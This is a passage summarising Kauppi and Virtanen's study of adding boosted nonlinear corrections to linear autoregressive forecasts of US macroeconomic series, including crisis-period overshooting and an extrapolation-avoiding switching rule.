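A forecaster can limit the effect of estimation error by starting with a linear model and adding a nonlinear correction. Kauppi and Virtanen (2021), in *Boosting Non-linear Predictability of Macroeconomic Time Series*, tested this on 128 monthly US series, using only each series' own last 12 months. They fitted a linear autoregression, then used boosting to predict its errors. All forecasts were direct, at horizons from 1 to 12 months.

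In tests starting in 1999, the two-stage method was more accurate than the linear model at 10 or more of the 12 horizons for 28 series, and the reverse was true for 10 series. But averaged over all series, the two methods performed similarly, and boosting without the linear first stage was clearly worse. Kauppi and Virtanen did not rely on significance tests because they found none reliable enough for this comparison.

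The gains were greatest for output and income. Employment series benefited mainly at horizons of up to six months, and price series generally did not benefit. These results are more encouraging than those of the earlier large studies, but they come from comparing boosting with an autoregression and do not cover factor models, VARMA models or time-series foundation models.

Kauppi and Virtanen explain why a linear model can forecast better even if the true process is nonlinear. The best linear forecast may be close to the true conditional mean, and the forecaster can estimate it more precisely. A stationary series also becomes less predictable as the horizon grows, which leaves less for a nonlinear model to improve. In their simulations, when the best possible MSFE was less than 90% of the best linear model's, boosting was more accurate than the linear model at every sample size they tried,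 from 200 to 1,000 observations. When the true process was linear and the sample had 200 observations, boosting alone raised the MSFE by about 10%.

The boosted model's forecasts also tended to overshoot during the financial crisis, when some series moved far outside their past range and the model had to extrapolate its fitted curves. When Kauppi and Virtanen ended the test period in 2007, before the crisis, the two-stage method was more accurate than the linear model at 10 or more horizons for 30 series, while the reverse held for 4.

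They also tried switching to the linear forecast whenever the nonlinear part would have to extrapolate. With this rule, the linear model was more accurate at 10 or more horizons for only 3 series over the full test period, including the crisis, and even for those the difference was negligible. Unlike the filters discussed earlier, this rule checks the inputs before making the forecast.
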